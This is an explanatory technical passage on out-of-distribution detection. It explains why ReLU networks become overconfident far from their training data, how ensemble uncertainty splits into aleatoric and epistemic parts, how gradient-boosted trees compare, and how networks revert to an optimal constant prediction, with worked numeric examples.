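# How neural networks and tree ensembles behave outside their training data, and what this means for detecting unfamiliar inputs

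## Classifiers, uncertainty scores and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It assigns a class even to inputs that resemble none of those examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such inputs, usually so that a person can look at them before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

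Suppose two models use the first 48 hours of a patient's intensive-care record to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of neural network. The other is a set of gradient-boosted trees (GBT), which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In one record, a missing decimal point turns a body temperature of 37.0 °C into 370, and no training record contains such a value. What probabilities will the two models return, and can those probabilities, or anything computed from them, show that the record is unfamiliar?

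Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested models on this sort of error. They took intensive-care records from two American databases, picked one feature at random, and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They tried many kinds of neural network but no trees, although a hospital or a bank would often use trees. Financial and medical data mostly come as tables with columns of different kinds, and Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, point out that people typically use boosted trees on such data.

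### Two ways of computing a probability

An MLP passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which has no upper or lower limit. Logits, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, puts it, are the inputs to the function that produces the probabilities. With several classes this function is the softmax:

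pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the leading class a probability of 0.881, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the most likely class, so it rises towards 1 as the gap widens.

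At each step, a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same stored value. In the textbook *AI for Business*, Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025) follow an iris flower through two such trees. In one, the flower's petal width of 1.3 cm is above the first threshold of 0.7 cm and its petal length of 4.1 cm is below the next threshold of 4.7 cm, so it lands in a leaf with 12 training flowers, all Versicolor. The tree therefore gives Versicolor a probability of 1. In the other tree, the flower lands in a leaf with one Setosa and nine Versicolor, so the probability is 0.1 for Setosa and 0.9 for Versicolor.

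Both of those trees belong to a random forest. A forest grows each tree independently on a random resample of the training data, considering only a random subset of the features at each split. It can label an input by taking a vote among the trees or by averaging their probabilities. The uncertainty measures below require the average.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence instead. Malinin and colleagues write the model after t steps as

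Fₜ(x) = Fₜ₋₁(x) + ε hₜ(x)

where hₜ is the newest tree and ε, the learning rate, shrinks its contribution. The training procedure fits each new tree to the errors that the sum so far still makes. In classification the running total is a logit, and the softmax (or the sigmoid, its two-class version) turns the final total into a probability. Suppose three trees contribute 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 to a starting value of 0. The total is 0.6 and the probability 0.646. A leaf in a boosted tree thus holds a correction to a score, where a leaf in a forest holds class proportions. One can still call it mixed or pure according to the labels of the training examples inside it, but the model's confidence depends on the total over all the trees, and no single leaf settles it.

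### What makes an input unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The temperature of 370 is far OOD because it lies well outside the training range. A near-OOD input has no values that far outside the range. Ulmer and colleagues give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The training data of a model built before the outbreak may include no patients with that combination of symptoms, even if it includes each symptom on its own.

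Papers define near and far OOD differently. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) define them by where the data come from. Patients are near OOD if they come from the same hospital database as the training data but differ in a characteristic such as sex, as when a model trained on women is tested on men. They are far OOD if they come from a different database. The paper also multiplies single features by 10, 100 or 1,000, and notes that this seems to turn near cases gradually into far ones. The range of the values is a more useful criterion for comparing networks with trees, because both kinds of model receive only the values and no information about a record's origin.

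An input may also belong to a class that was absent from the training data. In an example from Verbeke and colleagues, a model trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs will confidently label a camel as one or the other. Valdenegro-Toro traces this to the closed-set assumption, under which no classes exist beyond those in the training data. The softmax enforces this assumption because the probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, leaving no probability for "none of these". Inputs from a new class can be close to the training data or far from it. For example, a disease that no doctor has described before might leave every laboratory value within its usual range. An input can also come from a known class but look unfamiliar, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a drawing of one. New classes hardly arise for the mortality model, since patients either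 die or survive, so Ulmer and colleagues left them out of their tests.

### Entropy and its two parts

Confidence is the simplest thing to read off a prediction. A closely related measure, entropy, takes all the class probabilities into account:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and natural logarithms the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. A prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325, and one of 0.6 against 0.4 has 0.673, already close to the top. (With logarithms to base 2 the maximum would be 1. Nothing changes except the scale.)

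A single model cannot separate two quite different reasons for an uncertain prediction. Perhaps similar patients in the training data sometimes died and sometimes survived, so that no model could do better. Or perhaps there were no similar patients. The first is aleatoric uncertainty (AU), which comes from noise in the labels, and the second is epistemic uncertainty (EU), which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data. To tell them apart, researchers train several models and compare their predictions. For M models, or members, with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, use these formulas:

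TU = H(p̄)

AU = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

EU = TU − AU

Total uncertainty (TU) is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is TU minus AU. It equals the mutual information between the choice of member and the outcome, and it measures how much the members disagree. This split is standard, although Haas and Hüllermeier note that critics say it violates certain theoretical axioms. For a single model, TU equals AU, so EU is 0 by construction, even if the model has learned little about the input.

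The table works the formulas through for four ensembles of ten members and two classes, in natural logarithms.

| Probability of class 1 | Average | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 from all ten | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 1 from five, 0 from five | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 from five, 0.3 from five | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.468 | 0.205 |
| 0.99 from all ten | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

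In the first row, every member gives the same uncertain prediction, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. It is entirely epistemic in the second row, where every member's prediction is certain but half of them must be wrong. The third ensemble has the same average prediction as the first, and therefore the same total uncertainty, but about a third of it comes from disagreement between members. The last row shows what happens if all ten members return 0.99 for the patient with a temperature of 370: all three measures are close to zero, so none of them flags the input.

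Using EU as a warning sign assumes that models which agree on the training data will disagree away from it, but the formula does not ensure that they will. Malinin and colleagues reason that far from the training data, each set of learned parameters can yield a different prediction, so the diversity of the predictions is an estimate of what the models do not know. AU is supposed to describe noise in the labels, but a region without training examples has no labels from which a model could learn the noise. Verbeke and colleagues encounter this problem with a network that predicts a numerical quantity and has no basis for judging the noise beyond the edge of its data. The calculation still returns a number there, and whether it is high or low depends on how the model extrapolates.

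Each tree in a random forest can serve as a member of the ensemble because the trees are independent. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects those before it, so Malinin and colleagues argue that individual trees cannot count as separate models. An ensemble of boosted trees is therefore a set of complete boosted models, each with its own random variation in training.

### From a score to a detector

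In the notation of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a detector uses a function f to assign each input x a novelty score, and declares x to be OOD if f(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen threshold. Any of the quantities above can serve as f. The classic choice, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), is the negative of the highest softmax probability, so that low confidence gives a high score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and found the score still hard to beat as a general-purpose baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against relying on the probability itself, because their networks were often highly confident on wrong answers and on unfamiliar inputs. The score was useful only to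 the extent that confidence on familiar inputs was higher still.

Lowering the threshold λ catches more corrupted records but also sends more ordinary ones to a doctor for review. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn ID input, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three ordinary records score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two corrupted ones score 0.3 and 0.5. The corrupted record scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that puts every OOD input above every ID input gives 1.

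Such figures depend heavily on how far the unfamiliar data is from the familiar data. One detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. A poor reproduction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. On one hospital database, the autoencoder scored 0.965 when the unfamiliar patients came from a different database. It scored 0.50 when the familiar patients were those over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were everyone else.

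A score with an AUROC below 0.5 can still carry information, but it tends to rank OOD inputs below ID inputs. An AUROC of 0.0 means that every OOD input scored lower than every ID input, so the score separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. With AU as the score, the model would be less uncertain about every unfamiliar record than about any familiar one. Haas and Hüllermeier report average AUROCs of 0.0, to the precision they print, for the AU of MLP ensembles on several datasets. In the corruption test of Ulmer and colleagues, the AUROC of most networks started to fall as the multiplier grew and ended far below 0.5, because their predictions became less uncertain as the values became more extreme.

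An AUROC near 0.0 suggests that the model's confidence rises on inputs unlike its training data. Reversing the sign of the uncertainty score would give a near-perfect detector for that particular set of OOD inputs, but a hospital would have to know in advance that its unfamiliar records will have unusually low uncertainty. The reversed score would also miss any unfamiliar record to which the model correctly assigns high uncertainty.

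### The claim about mixed leaves

Haas and Hüllermeier give a reason to think boosted trees avoid this, in an appendix that compares ensembles of neural networks with ensembles of trees. They argue that neural networks extrapolate their decision function into regions without data, and so make confident predictions there with low AU, whereas trees do not extrapolate. With GBTs, they write, "OOD data will end up in mixed leaves", which makes the AU comparatively high. The caption to an accompanying illustration explains that an input outside the regions the trees have learned goes to "the nearest known leaf". That leaf may hold training examples with several different labels, which makes the prediction less confident, closer to 0.5 when there are two classes.

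They introduce this explanation with the word "presumably". They offer it to account for why EU was clearly the best of the three scores for MLPs but not always for boosted trees, and they did not inspect the leaves' contents. They write in the text that the unfamiliar input "will" end up in a mixed leaf, but in the caption that it "may". The difference matters because a leaf at the edge of the data can be mixed or pure, depending on which training examples share it. Even the iris flower, an ordinary input, reached a pure leaf in one tree and a mixed leaf in another.

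## Why a multilayer perceptron grows more confident with distance

Haas and Hüllermeier attribute the low uncertainty of neural networks on unfamiliar inputs to extrapolation. In a ReLU network, as an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, every logit eventually changes linearly with distance, and the gap between the largest logit and the others almost always grows without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence then tends to 1, using only the arithmetic of ReLU and a simple property of convex shapes.

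A network with one input and three hidden units is enough to follow the argument. Suppose its training data lie between −1 and 1. It gives class 0 a logit of 0 everywhere, and class 1 the logit

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x)

### A patchwork of straight pieces

A function is affine if it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line. ReLU is affine on each side of zero, but not as a whole, because its graph bends at zero. A unit is active when its sum is positive.

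For x between 0 and 1, only the unit ReLU(x) is active, so g(x) = 2x. Above 1, ReLU(x − 1) is also active, and g(x) = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1. Below 0, only ReLU(−x) is active, and g(x) = −2(−x) = 2x. The logit therefore rises with a slope of 2 throughout the data and keeps rising with a slope of 1 above x = 1.

Larger networks work the same way. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, write out the calculation for a network with two hidden layers:

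f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of input values, the W's and b's are the weights and constants of the three layers, and f(x) is the list of logits. For any particular input, one can replace each ReLU with a matrix D that has a 1 on its diagonal for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying out the brackets leaves a single affine function:

f(x) = Vx + a

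V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

The matrix V has one row per class and one column per feature, and each entry is the slope of one logit with respect to one feature. All inputs that activate the same units share the same V and a.

These inputs also form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. For a fixed pattern of active units, the sum entering each unit is an affine function of the input, so requiring that sum to be positive, or not positive, restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. The polytope is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive units, so it has finitely many polytopes. Only three of the eight possible patterns occur in the example.

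Hein and colleagues point out that the same description also applies to networks with leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero), convolutional layers, residual connections, and average and max pooling. It therefore covers many image classifiers as well as MLPs.

### The last polytope on a ray

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin, where all inputs are zero. Hein and colleagues show in their Lemma 3.1 that beyond some value of α, the ray stays in one polytope.

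The ray cannot leave a polytope and later return to it. Each polytope is convex, so if it contains two points on the ray, it also contains the whole segment between them. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray must enter a last one, and that polytope has to be unbounded to contain the rest of the ray. In the example, the ray to the right ends in the region x > 1 and the ray to the left in the region x < 0.

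The argument would work equally well for a ray that starts at a patient's actual record instead of at the origin.

### One logit outgrows the others

In this last polytope, V and a no longer change. Write vₖ for the row of V that belongs to class k. The logit of class k at the point αx is then

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ · x is the rate at which this logit grows along the ray. Let k* be the class with the highest rate. Its confidence is

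p(k*) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[α(vₖ* − vₗ) · x + aₖ* − aₗ]))

with the sum running over all other classes l. Every difference (vₖ* − vₗ) · x is positive, so as α grows, each term in the sum shrinks to 0 and the confidence tends to 1. This is Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues: for almost any x and any ε > 0, some α gives the point αx a confidence of at least 1 − ε.

The theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any polytope. If two classes had identical rows and the highest rate, the gap between their logits would stay fixed at the difference between their constants. With two classes and a difference of 2, the confidence would stay at 0.881 however far the ray went. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. The output can be constant, though, as in a network whose only hidden unit is ReLU(x), which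 returns the same logits for every negative x.

The exceptions implied by "almost" are the directions in which two rows give the same highest rate. With two classes, these directions run parallel to the decision boundary, the surface on which both classes have a probability of 0.5. Predictions stay uncertain for inputs close to the boundary, however far out those inputs lie. Within one polytope, these inputs form a strip of constant width, which takes up a smaller share of all directions as the distance grows.

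In the example, the rows for x > 1 are 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, so the condition holds. The values to the right are:

| x | Logit of class 1 | Probability of class 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| 1 (edge of the data) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.99998 | 0.0002 |

No training example lies to the right of x = 1, yet the network is far more confident at x = 10 than anywhere in its data. On the left, the slope is still 2, so confidence in class 0 rises even faster and reaches 0.998 at x = −3.

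The logit of a ReLU network has kinks, so it is misleading to call its extrapolation "smooth", as people sometimes do to contrast it with the steps of a decision tree. Beyond the last kink the logit is exactly linear, so it continues to change at the same rate at any distance. The probability saturates, changing less and less as it approaches 1. Between x = 3 and x = 10 the logit rises by 7 but the probability by only 0.018. In single-precision arithmetic, the usual number format for neural networks, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. Inputs of 20 and 2,000 therefore have identical probabilities, although their logits are 21 and 2,001.

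This also explains why AU has very low AUROCs as a detection score. If every member of an ensemble meets the theorem's condition, every member's entropy tends to 0 along almost every ray, and so AU, the average of these entropies, also tends to 0. An input far enough along such a ray then has a lower AU than any familiar input about which the members are at all unsure.

### What the theorem leaves open

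Confidence does not always start rising at the edge of the data. Suppose that at some point in the last polytope the logit of class 0 is 3 higher than that of class 1, and that the logit of class 1 rises by 0.5 relative to that of class 0 with each further unit of distance. Confidence starts at 0.953 in class 0, falls to 0.5 after 6 units, where the two classes tie, and returns to 0.953 after 12 units, now in class 1. After 20 units it is 0.999. With two classes, such a dip can happen at most once within the last polytope, but the unfamiliar inputs a detector receives might fall in it.

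The theorem also does not specify how far away an input must be before the network becomes highly confident. To measure this, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied all the pixel values by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They always found such a factor, and over 10,000 trials its median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). The effect was still possible in networks trained to give low confidence on noise.

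Pixel values have a fixed range, so most of these scaled images are not valid, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. It is more relevant to tabular features such as a laboratory value or an account balance, which have no fixed upper limit. When the researchers moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, however, at least 98.7% of them still had a confidence above 95%. On blurred noise images without any scaling, the digit network's average confidence was only 0.463, compared with 0.991 on real digits. An input can therefore be very unlike the training data and still get low confidence if it does not lie far enough out.

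### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. Developers usually choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. With T = 10, the example's logit of 11 at x = 10 becomes 1.1, and the confidence falls from 0.99998 to 0.75. But the divided logit still grows without limit, at a tenth of the old rate, and the confidence reaches 0.99998 again at x = 109. Hein and colleagues conclude that no temperature can prevent this effect. Rejecting low-confidence inputs would not help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

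With two classes, temperature scaling does not change the AUROC of confidence as a detection score, apart from rounding. It divides the gap between the logits by the same T for every input, so the inputs stay in the same order of confidence. A corrupted record that had higher confidence than an ordinary one before scaling still has higher confidence afterwards.

### One extreme feature is enough

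Hein and colleagues multiply all features by the same factor. Data errors are rarely like that, and in the record with a temperature of 370 °C only one value is wrong. Ulmer and Cinà therefore multiply a single feature d by a growing factor α and keep the others fixed. The input again moves along a straight line, so the convexity argument carries over, and the input ends in one unbounded polytope. There the logit of class k is

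fₖ = α vₖd x_d + rₖ

where vₖd is the entry of V for class k and feature d, and rₖ collects everything that does not depend on α. The class with the largest value of vₖd x_d pulls away from the others, and its probability tends to 1.

Their proof assumes that V has no zero entries in this polytope and that no two entries in column d are equal. For the limit of 1, it is enough that a single class has the largest vₖd x_d, because confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. The result fails if the decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the scaled feature, because the feature then has no effect on the prediction there and the other features determine the confidence. Ulmer and Cinà checked for zeros in a network trained on a standard artificial dataset of two interleaved crescents. About 6.3% of the points they plotted had a V with at least one zero, all of them in the same unbounded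 polytope. That network was small and had two inputs. Very small slopes may be more common in a hospital model with many features, some of them nearly irrelevant to mortality.

A very small slope can still produce high confidence if the error in the input is large. Suppose the hospital's software subtracts a mean of 37 from each temperature and divides by a standard deviation of 1, so that 370 enters the network as 333. If the gap between the two logits grows by 0.02 per standard deviation, an ordinary fever of 39 °C adds only 0.04 to the gap, but the corrupted value adds 6.66, enough to move a patient's predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.9987. Whether the model then predicts death or survival depends only on the sign of the slope.

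The same calculation explains why most networks in the corruption test of Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà became less uncertain at larger multipliers. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) later used the same kind of corruption to test detection methods, scaling one variable of tabular data and feeding the result to fully connected ReLU classifiers.

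A feature can also leave its training range without any error. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) use a brain scan, the person's history and the point in time to predict which of three stages of the disease a person will be in. Their training data cover 2005 to 2008, while two of their test sets cover 2016 to 2022 and 2023 to 2025. Because time moves forward, any such model will eventually receive time values beyond its training range. Hoffmann and Klein prove that ordinary ReLU classifiers, including those that adapt to each person's history, become overconfident in these long-term predictions.

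The argument doesn't apply to features that can't be scaled, such as blood group, and Ulmer and Cinà leave categorical and ordinal variables to future work. It also doesn't cover unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values, such as the symptoms of a new disease. Such an input may lie in any polytope, and the network's confidence can be high or low.

### How soon the line becomes straight

Because the number of polytopes is finite, a ReLU network must eventually become linear, but this could happen far beyond any realistic input. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how quickly it happens for networks with one hidden layer that learn to predict a number by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference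 between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an idealised network with infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps. Such a network can have infinitely many polytopes, so counting them would not have been enough to prove the result.

In their experiments, they trained ordinary networks of two or four layers on more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training data. Along each direction they recorded about 100 predictions, out to roughly ten times the training range, and fitted a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect straight line, exceeded 0.99 in more than 96% of the fits. A short curve just outside the data would barely lower R² over such a long stretch, so this result is stronger evidence about far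 inputs than about those right at the edge. The networks predicted numbers rather than classes. Logits probably behave similarly, since the architecture is the same, but the experiments did not test this.

Another experiment suggests why the bends stay near the data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks, each with at most 12 bends, to fit x² between −3 and 3 from 5, 10, 25 or 150 points. From the fewest points to the most, the number of noticeable bends rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. More data mainly improved the position of the bends. Outside the range, the network has no examples from which to learn where a bend should go, so the outermost piece continues.

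A ReLU network can therefore predict correctly outside its data only if the function is nearly linear along each direction from the origin. In the tests of Xu and colleagues, networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is also linear along each of these directions. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network extends |x| almost perfectly if the training data include the corner at zero. For x², the network continues from x = 3 along a line close to 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the true value of 36.

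A network can extrapolate even a linear function badly if the training data lie on only one side. Xu and colleagues proved that a network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training data covering all directions. When they held one feature constant, or allowed some features to take only positive values, the errors outside the training data grew much larger. They compare this with a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Such data lack some combinations of features, and the network may extend the wrong pattern to them.

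A classifier can be right to grow more confident far from its training data. Suppose that two equally common classes have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and 1. The log odds between them are then exactly 2x, so a linear logit is correct. At x = 10 the log odds are 20, and if the point came from either class, it almost certainly came from the one centred on 1. But the point is also nine standard deviations from the nearer centre, which makes it very unfamiliar. Confidence measures how much better one known class fits than the others, regardless of whether any of them fits well. A ReLU network's confidence far from its data is therefore a poor indicator of familiarity, even when that confidence is justified.

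### Other activation functions

The activation function, which each unit applies to the sum it receives, largely determines how the network's output behaves far from the training data. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that the output of a network with tanh units tends to a constant along every direction. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Far out along a ray, the sum entering each first-layer unit usually becomes very large, either positive or negative, and the unit's output settles at 1 or −1. Later layers then receive the same numbers at every point farther out, so the logits stop changing.

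Confidence in such a network therefore does not have to approach 1, but nothing makes it approach 0.5 either, and the constant it does approach may vary with direction. In the experiments in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), classifiers with tanh units settled at a probability of about 0.8 far from the data, where ReLU classifiers reached 1. This is an improvement, but a doctor who saw a probability of 0.8 would have no reason to suspect that the record was unfamiliar.

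With sigmoid units, which squeeze numbers into the range from 0 to 1, a network's prediction can keep changing beyond the edge of the data before it levels off. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3. The target is 9 at both ends, but the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If a classifier's logits behaved the same way, its confidence could keep rising well beyond the edge. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared activation functions in Bayesian networks, which use a distribution over weights instead of single values. Sigmoid networks could remain overconfident far outside the data. Sine and cosine gave the best AUROCs, because their predictions keep oscillating and uncertainty rises sharply just beyond the data. Ziyin and colleagues caution that sine units are hard to train,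 because shifting a unit's input by a full period gives the same output and so creates infinitely many equivalent solutions.

It is less obvious whether the same holds for GELU, a rounded version of ReLU that is common in the transformers behind language models. GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so its output is close to x for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, but Ziyin and colleagues argue that their proof of linear tails covers any continuous function that approaches ReLU at both ends, as GELU does.

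One might still expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other, as a single unit does. Rocha and colleagues measured growth on both sides. They trained a network with 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. Of these units, 34 had a positive input weight and grew to the right, while 30 had a negative one and grew to the left. Together they gave the network a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, against a true value of 40,000. The simplest case needs only two units with opposite weights:

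xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(Φ(x) − Φ(−x))

Far from zero the bracket is close to 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum approaches |x|.

Of 15 GELU networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 had outputs that diverged on both sides. The other network's output flattened on the left because all its input weights were positive after training. All 15 were regression networks, so their outputs correspond to the logits of a classifier. If the gap between two logits grew in the same way, the softmax would turn it into a confidence close to 1, as with ReLU.

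Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing between layers and can keep them from growing. Larger networks often include them, and those with many inputs may drift towards an average prediction instead of diverging.

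## When networks fall back to an average prediction instead

Neural networks often become less confident on unfamiliar photographs and text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards a constant, which is usually close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input.

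### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues call this prediction the optimal constant solution. It is the single output f with the lowest average loss L over the N training labels:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The constant prediction that minimises this loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. Suppose that 12% of the patients in the mortality model's training data died. Predicting a 0.12 probability of death for every patient gives an average loss of 0.367, compared with 0.693 for predicting 0.5. For squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label.

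A network that reverts to this constant can still look confident. With ten equally common classes, the constant has a confidence of only 0.1, far below a typical prediction on familiar data. But its confidence is 0.88 in the mortality example, and 0.99 in a fraud model trained on data where one payment in 100 is fraudulent. A record with a predicted risk of 0.12 looks like an average patient, and ordinary borderline patients would come ahead of it in any review queue.

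### Evidence from images and text

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, six with class labels and two with numerical labels. The ResNet and VGG networks in the table are convolutional networks for images, and DistilBERT is a small transformer for text.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of the same classes with noise and other corruptions | ResNet20 |
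| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and other renditions | ResNet50 |
| Product pictures (OfficeHome) | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| Two collections of photographs (BREEDS) | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| Faces, to predict age (UTKFace) | Blurred faces | VGG-style |

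A simple classifier, trained to tell each test set apart from the training data, measured how unfamiliar that test set was. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's predictions came to the optimal constant. The trend held for cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian loss, under which the network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation grew as the test sets became less familiar, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

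With squared error, the network was trained to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for abstaining. As CIFAR-10 images became noisier, the predicted rewards approached these values, and abstaining more often had the highest predicted reward. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining is never a correct label.

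The result for reviews is weaker evidence than the others. To amplify the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* found that networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

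### How the input loses its influence

Kang and colleagues propose that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds constants called biases. After training, W responds mainly to the few directions in feature space that the training inputs occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input lie more in other directions, so Wφ is smaller. The next layer receives this weaker signal, which also aligns poorly with its own weights, and shrinks it further. By the last layers, the biases dominate, and they are the same for every input.

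Suppose the last layer of the mortality model computes the log odds of death as 2φ₁ + 0φ₂ − 2. A familiar patient with features (3, 0) gets log odds of 4, or a 0.982 probability of death. An unfamiliar patient with features (0, 3), which are equally large overall, gets log odds of −2, or a probability of 0.119, which is almost exactly the share of patients who died.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, using increasing rotation or noise. In the later layers, Wφ shrank as the distortion increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the main directions of the next weight matrix. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output came close to the optimal constant. A larger network for ImageNet showed the same trends. Two later papers on image classifiers also found weaker features for unfamiliar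 images. In *DAVIS* (2026), the average, spread and maximum of most features were lower, and in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), these images clustered near the origin of feature space.

It is less clear why the biases should encode the average label. Kang and colleagues analyze a simplified two-class network whose only bias is at the output. They prove that this bias becomes proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias approximates the optimal constant if those examples have the same class balance as the whole dataset, but the proof does not guarantee that they do.

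Reversion also fails if an unfamiliar input contains more of what the weights respond to. Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, which produced larger features at every layer and moved the predictions further from the constant than on ordinary digits. The age-predicting network reverted on blurred faces but not on faces with impulse noise, which scatters corrupted pixels over the image. On the noisy faces, the features grew and the predicted ages rose. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

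### Why both results can hold for the same network

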